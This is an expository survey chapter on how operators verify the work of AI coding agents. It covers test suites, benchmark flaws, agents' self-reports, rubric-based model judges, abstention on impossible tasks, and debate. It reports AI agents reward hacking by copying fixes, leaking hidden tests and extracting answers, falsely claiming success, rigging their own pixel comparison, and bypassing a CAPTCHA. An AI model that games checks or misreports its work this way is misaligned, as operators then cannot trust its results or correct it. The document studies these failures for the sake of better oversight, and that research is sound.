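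Overapproximation works badly for modeling people. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asks how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. If the model allows any text to persuade any reader of anything, no text is safe, and only an AI that never writes to anyone can be guaranteed safe. With a narrower model, someone has to show that people cannot be manipulated in the ways it leaves out.

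The post defends the approach and calls an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive critiques of it. Dickson objects that advocates expect to prove that complex systems in the physical world will never fail. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the safety specification may contain probabilities, so the goal is a measurable level of risk rather than perfection. His reply corrects Dickson's description of the goal, but a bound on the probability of harm is still only as reliable as the world model used to derive it.

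In another exchange under the post, one commenter finds it laughable that anyone could specify and verify safety properties that matter. A second largely agrees that the proposals are immature but would keep the part about software security. That seems right to me, because verifying software takes much less of a world model. Every input to the document converter is a string of bytes, so someone could prove that no input makes the converter write outside its output folder. Clark Barrett, who coauthored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now co-leads &Truth.

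### Steering a coding team with tests

Large coding teams mostly work from tests. For the C compiler that 16 Claude agents wrote in February 2026, Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He warns that the agents will solve the wrong problem unless the verifier is nearly perfect. He gathered existing compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks on every change.

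He also adapted the tests to the way the agents worked. They couldn't keep track of time and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent got the same sample every time, which let it tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered the whole suite.

This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge test, so the agents all ended up fixing the same bug. Carlini then used the existing compiler GCC as a reference. His harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with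 GCC and try again. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files.

After two weeks and just under $20,000, the compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build Linux. The tests did not show whether it could replace an existing compiler, and Carlini says it could not. The code it generated with all optimisations on was less efficient than GCC's with all of them off, and fixes and new features often broke something else. Willison (2026) reports that the compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the source code and was generally impressed. Carlini was uneasy, writing that with autonomous systems it is "easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

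Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system of agents that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used to build a web browser. The system ran for a week without intervention and saved around 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. Cursor first required every change to be completely correct, but one typo could then halt the whole system because agents all tried to fix the same error and got in each other's way. When Cursor dropped the requirement, the error rate stayed small and steady. Lin concludes that a team of agents may need to tolerate some errors while it works, with a separate clean-up before each release.

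The browser's larger problems came from the agents' instructions. The agents were told to implement web standards, and they worked in depth on features that few sites use. They were supposed to build the browser from scratch, but they used existing libraries until the instructions for a later run listed the ones to avoid. Cursor had taken reasonable speed for granted and got it only after adding explicit instructions and time limits. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin later judged the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

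For its next project, Cursor used a stricter test. It asked teams of agents to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without internet access, the source code or the original program. It graded their work on millions of database queries with known answers and never told the agents about these tests. Afterwards, people reviewed the code and the runs for cheating and checked that the agents had built more than the tests covered.

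With a new version of Cursor's harness, all four combinations of models eventually passed the whole test suite. The old harness also did so with one of these combinations, but it used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, while the new one used 9,908. Both programs got the same score, although the shorter one would probably be much easier to maintain. The suite checks query results, so it also doesn't measure how fast the database is or whether its data survive a power cut.

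### When tests reject good work and accept bad work

Many of the tests in coding benchmarks are wrong, even though experts have often vetted them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent sees a problem description and the code, but not the tests, which come from the original human fix. Three engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

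OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One suite imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One problem from a mathematics library describes a single bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

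The flawed problems that OpenAI identified make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that a model struggled with, so these figures don't mean that most of the benchmark is broken. Picking problems this way is good for finding tests that reject correct solutions, but it will mostly miss tests that are too easy to pass.

The audit did find a different reason to distrust a pass, since a model may succeed with the help of information missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not spell out, and the model's reasoning contained information about that parameter from the software's release notes. An equally good programmer who had never seen those notes could have failed.

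OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. This time, the faults included tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so the AI-assisted review may have been worse at spotting it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

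The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Such copying is a form of *reward hacking*, scoring well on a check in a way its designers did not intend.

Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, cites a Cursor study in which Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, the model had looked up the answer to about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points when it couldn't. It could evidently have solved most of those tasks on its own, but a test of the final code can't show that.

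How an evaluation scores cheating can matter more than anything else in it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

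When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the longest tasks had no data left.

None of these scoring rules accurately measures the model's ability, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability, while counting it as a success credits it with work it didn't do. METR also notes that the wording of the task and the instructions in the harness can affect how often a model cheats.

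### Thousands of attempts at one test

A hole in a test that one programmer would almost never hit can become a near certainty for a large team. If the verifier accepts each bad attempt with probability *f*, it rejects all of *n* independent bad attempts with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so at least one passes with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With *f* = 0.001, the risk is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. To keep the risk below 1% over 10,000 attempts, *f* has to be at most about one in a million.

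The formula assumes that every attempt is bad. If some are good, the verifier may accept a good one first. Suppose the team stops at the first acceptance, and the verifier has the same *f* and never rejects good work. The chance that the accepted work is bad is then just under 1% if one attempt in ten is good, and 99% if one in 100,000 is. Allowing more attempts doesn't change either figure, but it makes the verifier more likely to accept something.

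Because copies of one model share mistakes, the chance that at least one bad attempt passes can be much lower than the formula gives. If 10,000 attempts contain only 50 different mistakes, and the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same mistake, the chance falls from near certainty to about 5%. If every agent makes the same mistake, the chance is 0.1% however many agents there are. But if that mistake passes, it passes for all of them, so a thousand agents passing the same tests provide no more evidence than one.

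Deliberate search has the opposite effect, and its strength depends on how much each rejection reveals. If a hidden test has 20 yes-or-no answers, a team that guesses blindly has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing on each attempt. If the harness reports how many answers were right, a team that knows nothing about the subject can change one answer at a time and pass within 21 attempts. If the harness reports which answers were wrong, the same team can pass by the second attempt.

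Carlini's agents needed feedback to make progress, so operators can't withhold all of it. They can keep two test suites, one for the team to use as it works and a hidden one for the final verdict. The hidden suite loses some of its value each time the team learns a result and tries again.

A second hidden test suite helps if it misses different errors from the first. If two suites each accept one bad attempt in 1,000 and their errors are independent, only one bad attempt in a million would pass both. That brings the risk of accepting a bad attempt over 10,000 blind attempts back to about 1%. If the same person wrote both suites from the same misunderstanding of the task, the second may add almost nothing.

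## Agents' own reports and model judges that apply rubrics

Some of the document converter's requirements, such as a manual that a newcomer can follow, can't be turned into tests. For these, an operator who can't read everything has two sources of information that take little effort to use. A *self-report* is an agent's own statement that it has finished or checked its work. A *model judge* is a language model that acts as the verifier, usually by grading the work against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

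### What agents report when they have failed

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several harnesses on three benchmarks. They inspected every failure by one combination, the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness, on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The agent failed 45 of the tasks. It finished 35 of those runs with a final report, and in each one it stated that it had verified every requirement.

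If the 18 successful runs all ended with the same claim, 18 of 53 such reports (34%) would have been true. The agent solved 29% of the tasks overall, so its report would have given the operator almost no information about whether it had solved a task.

In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but explained it away, for instance as a defect in its own test. Each time, the official grader then failed the item the agent had dismissed. Reminders didn't help much. openJiuwen asks the agent to recheck every requirement before it finishes, and this prompt appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read closely.

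Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured the problem across many more models. The data include 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents from eight model families. The benchmark compares the final database with the required one, so Advani could compare each agent's closing message with the actual outcome. A *false success* is a run in which the agent claims to have completed the action although the task failed. It is the reverse of the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found, in which the agent reached the right end state but acted wrongly along the way. A pattern-matching program classified the closing messages, and human reviewers agreed with it on 91.5% of the 200 they checked.

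| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld (tasks in personal apps) | 1,879 | 76% |

The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer in its long reasoning that an action must have worked, instead of checking. The AppWorld agents wrote "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody had to interpret their wording. But they ran on old models such as GPT-4o, and the 76% covers only failed runs in which the agent made an explicit claim.

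In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. Advani suggests that an agent may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but offers this only as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain and had 15 false successes.

All these figures are shares of *failed* runs. The agents completed 82% of the τ²-bench tasks, so if every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 93% of those claims were true. If agents claim success after the same share of failed runs, their reports are mostly reliable on easy tasks but almost worthless on hard ones, because more runs fail.

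An agent's report of success can be wrong even when a proof assistant checks its work, if the agent chooses what gets checked. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (Xie, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. In preliminary runs, the agent wrote a test file, which Rocq correctly accepted, and then reported that the original task was complete. At other times it left theorems unproved or finished only some of those requested. The harness now requires the intended file to compile and looks for a finished proof of each requested theorem before it marks a proof task as done. This check would still miss an axiom that the agent added elsewhere in the file.

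### Checking against a criterion of one's own

The agents in these hard tasks did run checks, but they had to invent their own standard because the official tests were hidden. A self-made check is good evidence only if it fails when the work is wrong. An agent that misreads a requirement is likely to make the same mistake in both the work and the check, so the faulty work will pass.

In one of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, this happened even after a lot of honest work. The agent had to design the chip of an 8-bit games console, and the chip's simulated video output had to match a reference image pixel by pixel. The task included a test program for the console but not the reference image, so the agent wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with the model's. Real repairs cut the number of mismatched pixels by a factor of more than 100.

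To get rid of the remaining mismatches, the agent changed which frames it compared. It compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the chip's output, counted zero mismatches and reported that the output was pixel-perfect. When the harness prompted it to recheck, the agent spent seven more turns on the same comparison. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

In another harness, the same model also had to build its own comparison, but it repaired the remaining defect and passed. An agent that invents its own criterion can therefore still succeed. Both agents reported zero mismatches at the end, so a verifier who reads only their final reports cannot tell which one repaired the defect. The verifier also needs to know what each agent compared.

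### Grading with a rubric

A model judge can apply a standard that the agent being judged didn't choose. An early method, AgentEval (2024), divided this work among three agents. One proposed criteria for a task, another graded solutions against them, and the third tested whether the criteria were stable and could distinguish good solutions from damaged ones.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the Universal Verifier, a more elaborate judge they built at Microsoft for agents that operate websites. Its basic procedure would also work for the converter's manual.

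1. **Write the criteria from the task alone.** The judge has not yet seen the work. For the manual, it might require installation instructions (5 points), a working example (3 points) and an explanation of common errors (2 points).
2. **Gather evidence for each criterion.** The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot from the run for its relevance to every criterion, then examines the most relevant few for each one. This keeps an important moment in the middle of a long run from getting lost.
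3. **Grade each criterion separately.** The judge records how many points the work earned and why.
4. **Combine the grades.** The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that applied.

A manual with good instructions, a good example and nothing on errors would score 8 out of 10. The average can't show whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on how much the operator cares about errors. The Universal Verifier therefore produces two results. The *process score* is this average and measures how well the agent carried out its job. The *outcome* is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

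### Faults in rubrics

When Rosset and colleagues let a language model write the criteria, it often invented requirements. In one task, the user asked for a live music event on the ticket site Eventbrite and for songs by the artists on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information and links, so agents lost points for omitting details the user had not requested. To address this, the researchers instructed the model to include only what the task requires.

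Other rubrics penalized one error twice. In another task, the agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. A naive rubric would deduct points for choosing the wrong singer and again for reporting the wrong person's net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points for the choice, then checks whether the agent correctly looked up the net worth of the singer it chose. This makes the process score fairer, but the user still gets the wrong answer, which is a good reason to keep a separate outcome verdict.

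Early versions of the system wrote and applied the rubric in a single step, and the model tended to write lenient criteria that matched what the agent had done. Writing the rubric before the judge saw the run kept the agent's actions from influencing the criteria.

Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, only one of the two criteria applies. The judge marks such criteria as conditional and drops the irrelevant one after seeing what the shop had in stock. A rubric written in advance can't list every unrequested side effect, so the judge also checks for these in a separate pass. An example is an item the agent added to the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times.

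In-house experts labelled 140 runs as successes or failures. The finished system accepted 1% of the runs they labelled failures and rejected 32% of those they labelled successes. On 106 runs that outside annotators labelled, it accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They measure this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the outside annotators' runs, the system scored 0.58, and pairs of annotators scored between 0.53 and 0.57. However, agreement was only 0.39 before the annotators read the system's reasoning and 0.63 afterwards. Of the 34 outcome verdicts that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure.

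Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had given credit to an agent that found a list of maps but never passed it on to the user. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The κ values don't distinguish corrections from deference, which makes the comparison with human agreement less reassuring.

### Model judges and state checks

Where a program can inspect the end state directly, it usually does better than a model judge. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a program reads the saved files, settings and databases to check what the agent changed. They compared these checks with a model judge on 120 completed runs that people had also graded. The judge read the record of the agent's actions, picked out the relevant steps and looked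 at the screenshots.

| | State checks | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people on the whole task | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Agreed with people on single criteria | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is much wider for whole tasks because a task has about seven criteria on average, and a mistake on any one of them can change the verdict. Many of the judge's mistakes involved details that are hard to see. For example, if an agent typed two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot would look almost the same.

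The comparison somewhat favours the state checks. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that programs couldn't fully check, such as those that required checking whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. The programs also needed a lot of debugging, before which they agreed with people on 85.2% of the same 120 tasks, not far ahead of the judge. The debugging showed that a poor verifier can still help find faults in a better one. The developers ran 450 easy practice tasks and looked for disagreements between the programs and a model's assessment. They found disagreements on 159 tasks. Errors in the programs caused 76 of these, and an automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76.

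OpenComputer also shows that an agent's score depends heavily on how grades are combined. GPT-5.4 satisfied 88.4% of the criteria on average but completed only 68.3% of the tasks.

A more serious weakness is that a judge relying on the agent's account can mistake a false success for a real one. Advani asked five judge models to tell the two apart in τ²-bench runs. Given one randomly chosen run of each kind, the best judge would identify the false success 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and that was with the agent's closing message removed. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise this figure. Three judges from different developers all gave more credit to runs that ended in confident language, whatever the outcome.

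These judges could read the run but not query the database, and stronger models exist now. Still, a simple program that counts words and word pairs, trained on runs with known outcomes, did better with similar information. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for human review, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its accuracy dropped sharply when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. It had learned the wording agents use when they are wrong in one setting, so it can help reviewers choose runs to inspect but is too unreliable to give a final verdict.

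### Making the judge show its evidence

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a judge that must check a claim against its source before relying on it. Sauron can search the final state and the run record. In one example, an assistant had to track a user's February spending and update a savings report. One criterion required the Amazon total in the report to match the account data. Sauron's investigator, a language model, found $1,147 in the report but $1,832.48 in the record of the account lookup.

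In Sauron, each finding must cite its source passage. A separate component fetches the passage and compares exact values mechanically. If a finding needs interpretation, the component makes another model call with only the finding and the passage, so that the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence the result. Sauron marks a criterion as met only if confirmed findings support that verdict, and as unmet if the search budget runs out first. Every verdict lists its evidence, which a person can check without repeating the whole search.

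On 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant runs, Sauron identified 97% of those that people had marked as unmet, and 94% of its "unmet" verdicts were correct. The corresponding figures for the strongest alternative, Gandalf, which inspects the final state but not the run record, were 94% and 90%.

The difference was much larger when Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in runs, including fabricated claims and actions that silently changed nothing. Sauron detected 97% of the faulty runs and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean ones. Gandalf detected 74% even when it received the full run record, with false alarms on 7%. Giving Gandalf the record did not make it compare the agent's actions with what they had changed.

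Tests with parts of Sauron switched off suggest that most of the benefit comes from access to the record. Removing that access lowered F1, a score that combines the two percentages above, from 0.96 to 0.81. Removing the separate check of findings lowered F1 only to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%, so an operator might reasonably skip that check for routine work.

Sauron's developers ran these tests themselves, and both sets of runs came from their own collection and used a single model as the agent. On TRAIL, an outside benchmark of real agent errors, Sauron beat its rivals but scored far below 97%. It correctly identified both the type and location of 44% of the errors in one part of the benchmark and 10% in the other, which consists of coding runs. TRAIL is harder because the judge has to search a whole run for any of 21 kinds of error, whereas a good rubric specifies what to look for.

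Sanayei and colleagues also reviewed all 65 disagreements between Sauron and people on the 2,586 criteria. Of these, 62 were over how to interpret the criterion, and Sauron's interpretation was usually stricter. Better evidence can't resolve such a disagreement, so the operator has to reword the criterion more clearly or decide what it means.

### How far to trust an acceptance

The opening section gave a formula for the share of accepted work that is bad. One minus that share is the probability that accepted work is done:

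P(done | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Here *p* is the share of submitted work that is done, *t* is the probability that the judge accepts finished work, and *f* is the probability that it accepts unfinished work. If *p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, then out of 100 submissions the judge accepts 27 that are finished and 7 that are not, so 27 of its 34 acceptances (79%) are correct.

Halving *f* to 0.05 raises this probability to 89%. Raising *t* to 1, so that the judge never rejects good work, raises it only to 81%. An operator who mainly fears accepting bad work therefore gains more from a stricter judge than from a more lenient one. The formula also explains why the self-reports on Terminal-Bench were nearly useless. If every run ends with a claim of success, then *t* and *f* are both 1, and the probability after reading the claim is still *p*.

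Rosset and colleagues measured error rates for the Universal Verifier and two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and these rates can go directly into the formula. The last column assumes that 30% of the work is done.

| Judge | Runs labelled by | Accepts good work (*t*) | Accepts bad work (*f*) | Accepted work that is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | In-house experts | 76% | 45% | 42% |
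| WebJudge | In-house experts | 67% | 22% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | In-house experts | 68% | 1% | 97% |
| WebVoyager | Outside annotators | 88% | 60% | 39% |
| WebJudge | Outside annotators | 88% | 40% | 49% |
| Universal Verifier | Outside annotators | 69% | 8% | 79% |

The 97% is uncertain because it depends on the 1% rate, which comes from only 140 runs. If the true rate were 4%, the result would be 88%. Upgrading the model in an older judge isn't enough to fix it. With GPT-5.2, the WebVoyager judge accepted 10% of bad work on the experts' runs instead of 45%, but it rejected 44% of good work instead of 24%.

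The uncertainty compounds across a team of agents. Suppose ten subagents each deliver one part of a project, a judge accepts all ten parts, and each accepted part has a 79% chance of being done, as calculated above. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten parts are done is about 10%.

Adding a second judge helps less if it overlooks the same things as the first, which is likely when both are built on the same model. Suppose two judges with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 both accept the work. If their errors are independent, the probability that the work is done is 97%. If the second always repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 79%, the same as with one judge. If the second repeats half of the first one's false acceptances and 95% of its correct ones, the probability is 88%.

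Adding still more copies soon stops helping, because voting can't remove errors that every copy makes. If 5% of bad work fools every copy of the model, *f* can't fall below 5% however many copies vote, and the probability can't rise above 90% when 30% of the work is done. Repeated judging does remove errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which is why the Universal Verifier can run its scoring several times and take the median or the majority.

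Judges from different developers may also share blind spots. The three that Advani examined for this all favored confident language. This evidence is indirect because it concerns each judge's average tendency, not how often the judges were wrong about the same run. A second check is more useful if it draws on different evidence, such as a state check alongside a judge that reads the run record. In another approach, called debate, models argue against each other in front of the judge.

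The formula also treats *f* as fixed, but an agent that learns what a judge rewards will raise *f*, which is a form of reward hacking. The figures for confident language suggest that sounding confident is an easy way to start.

### When the task cannot be done

On an impossible task, *p* is 0, so every completion claim the verifier accepts is false. The correct result is a report that explains why the task can't be done. If the verifier recognises only completed work, an honest report always fails, while a false claim of success passes with probability *f*. Training or selection based on these verdicts will favour agents that make false claims.

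The verifier therefore needs a way to accept justified reports of failure without letting agents use such reports to avoid hard work. Suppose the converter needs a software package that none of the permitted collections offers. A useful report names the package and the collections the agent searched, so the verifier can repeat the search. A report that no solution exists is much harder to check because it is a claim about every possible approach.

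The Universal Verifier handles this by judging process and outcome separately. An agent that reaches a login page without a password, or finds a product sold out, can still get full process credit if it reports the obstacle. The outcome still counts as a failure because the user did not get what they asked for. An agent that gives up after a single failed attempt loses process credit as well.

Researchers call the decision to stop and report *abstention*. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 60 pairs of tasks. Each pair uses the same request in two versions of a simulated environment, so an agent can tell the versions apart only by investigating. The researchers started with a task that an independent agent had solved, then changed the data, tools or permissions to make it impossible. Model reviewers looked for ways the task could still be done, and the researchers reviewed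 the pairs by hand.

The pairs also expose agents that abstain too readily. The last row below is a hypothetical agent that always gives up.

| Agent | Abstained on impossible tasks | Completed possible tasks | Got both halves of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, basic harness | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| The same, with an added instruction to abstain | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| The same, with an improved harness | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
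| Always gives up | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The added instruction mostly made the agent more hesitant. The researchers' system produced the improved harness over six rounds, alternating between creating tasks that the agent got wrong and revising the harness. The revisions included checks on whether the evidence justified stopping, whether different sources agreed and whether the agent had the necessary permissions. Among the 20 models that Luo and colleagues tried with the basic harness, the abstention rate on impossible tasks ranged from 6.7% for Mistral Large 3 to 81.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Even GPT-6 Astra got only 70% of the pairs right with the basic harness and 80% with the improved one.

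In these pairs, the researchers know which tasks are impossible because they designed them that way. Ordinary graders often lack this information and give no credit for stopping. In one task that Li and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated programs. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of those runs ended there and scored zero. In the third, the openJiuwen harness twice sent a standard message to continue working. The agent then installed speech-recognition software, passed the CAPTCHA by transcribing its audio version, and finished the task. That run received full marks, although many operators would have preferred the agent to wait for the user.

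## Debate and other ways for a weaker judge to check stronger agents

A judge that knows less than the agents it is checking can't reliably grade their work as a whole, but it may be able to settle one small point, such as whether a particular command runs. *Debate* is a procedure for finding a small point on which the whole verdict depends. Two agents argue about the work, each attacking the weakest step in the other's case, and the judge rules on the step they still dispute at the end. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems, in the hope that agents rewarded for winning would learn to give answers that withstand criticism. An operator can also use it to check finished work.

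### A debate about a manual

Suppose the document converter comes with a 400-page manual, and the operator has to decide whether a newcomer can follow it. One agent, Alice, defends the manual, and another, Bob, attacks it. They take turns making short statements, and whatever one wins, the other loses.

1. Alice claims that a newcomer can convert any supported file by following the manual.
2. Bob replies that the commands in the footnotes chapter stop with an error.
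3. Alice answers that they work once the reader has installed a font package, as page 12 explains.
4. Bob answers that page 12 gives this instruction only to Mac users, and that the commands also fail on Linux without the package.

The judge reads page 12 and runs one command on a Linux machine. If Bob is right, the manual has a fault that would stop a newcomer. If he is wrong, Alice wins, and the judge hasn't looked at the other 399 pages.

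Alice's win is evidence about those pages because Bob could have attacked any of them. If he is good at finding faults and wants to win, he will have picked the worst fault he could find. An agent loses if it drops its line of argument for a new one. Otherwise Bob could raise a hundred complaints in turn, and the judge would end up reading the whole manual.

### What perfect play could achieve

Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count that far, but Alice also has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half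 in the same way. After at most 20 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

The general result concerns a judge H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the question q. Alice can win if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement x₃, and so on until the judge accepts. With x₁ alone, this describes the NP problems of the opening section, where one agent presents evidence and the judge checks it. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate can decide every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to read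 only a few places in the transcript, and that their number grows with the logarithm of the question's size.

Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy because its assumptions are strong. It assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can require unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know the true counts himself to catch Alice's extra prime. The theorem also assumes that the judge never errs on the final step and that the debaters reveal evidence they can't forge, since a debate about a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. In a debate about a team's work, the files and run records should therefore come from the harness, not from the debaters.

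### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, which lets a dishonest one hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides all its possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Her opponent, Bob, can use a quick mathematical test to show that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her thousand claims is false. But to know which one to challenge, he would have to locate a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a well-chosen number of this size.

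Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. In the example, the judge could run the quick test and ignore the argument. But there may be no quick test for a long argument about something like a security design, and then the judge can't tell an honest critic who can't point to a faulty step from one who has no case.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have proposed two remedies. The first, *doubly-efficient debate* (2023), is for claims that follow from a procedure with a manageable number of steps. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob carries out the same procedure and points to a step where Alice's result is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. The method works only if such a procedure exists and the honest debater can complete it, which rules out conclusions an agent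 reached by intuition and can't break down.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets out the second, which no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, now called the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses the subclaim whose probability she thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something the judge can check.

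If one of a hundred subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can assign each a 99% probability of being true. Alice can't gain by challenging any of these estimates, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If her conclusion needs all hundred subclaims to be true, Bob doesn't have to accept it, because estimates of 99% for each subclaim are compatible with the conclusion being false.

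This protection also hinders honest provers. An honest argument that needs all hundred steps would receive the same estimates, and it is hard to show that a probability is 100% rather than 99%. The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. It also requires that the claim can be broken into pieces the judge can check, and that the estimator responds to the prover as well as possible.

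### Solutions written to be checked

A *prover-verifier game* trains a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains one model, the prover, to play two roles. The helpful role is rewarded most for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The goal is a helpful prover whose solutions are always correct and convincing, and a verifier that rejects wrong solutions from any sneaky prover in the same model family. A prover from a different or stronger family might still get a wrong solution accepted.

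Training a model to be easy to check can make it less accurate, an effect known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes splitting the work between a fixed solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Both approaches define success using problems with known answers. For work such as the manual, the operator would have to hope that a model trained on those problems still writes checkable solutions.

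Sometimes only one agent is available, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting the agent's claim based only on checks that each have a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. That maximum has to hold whatever the agent said earlier, because its answers can influence the person's next question.

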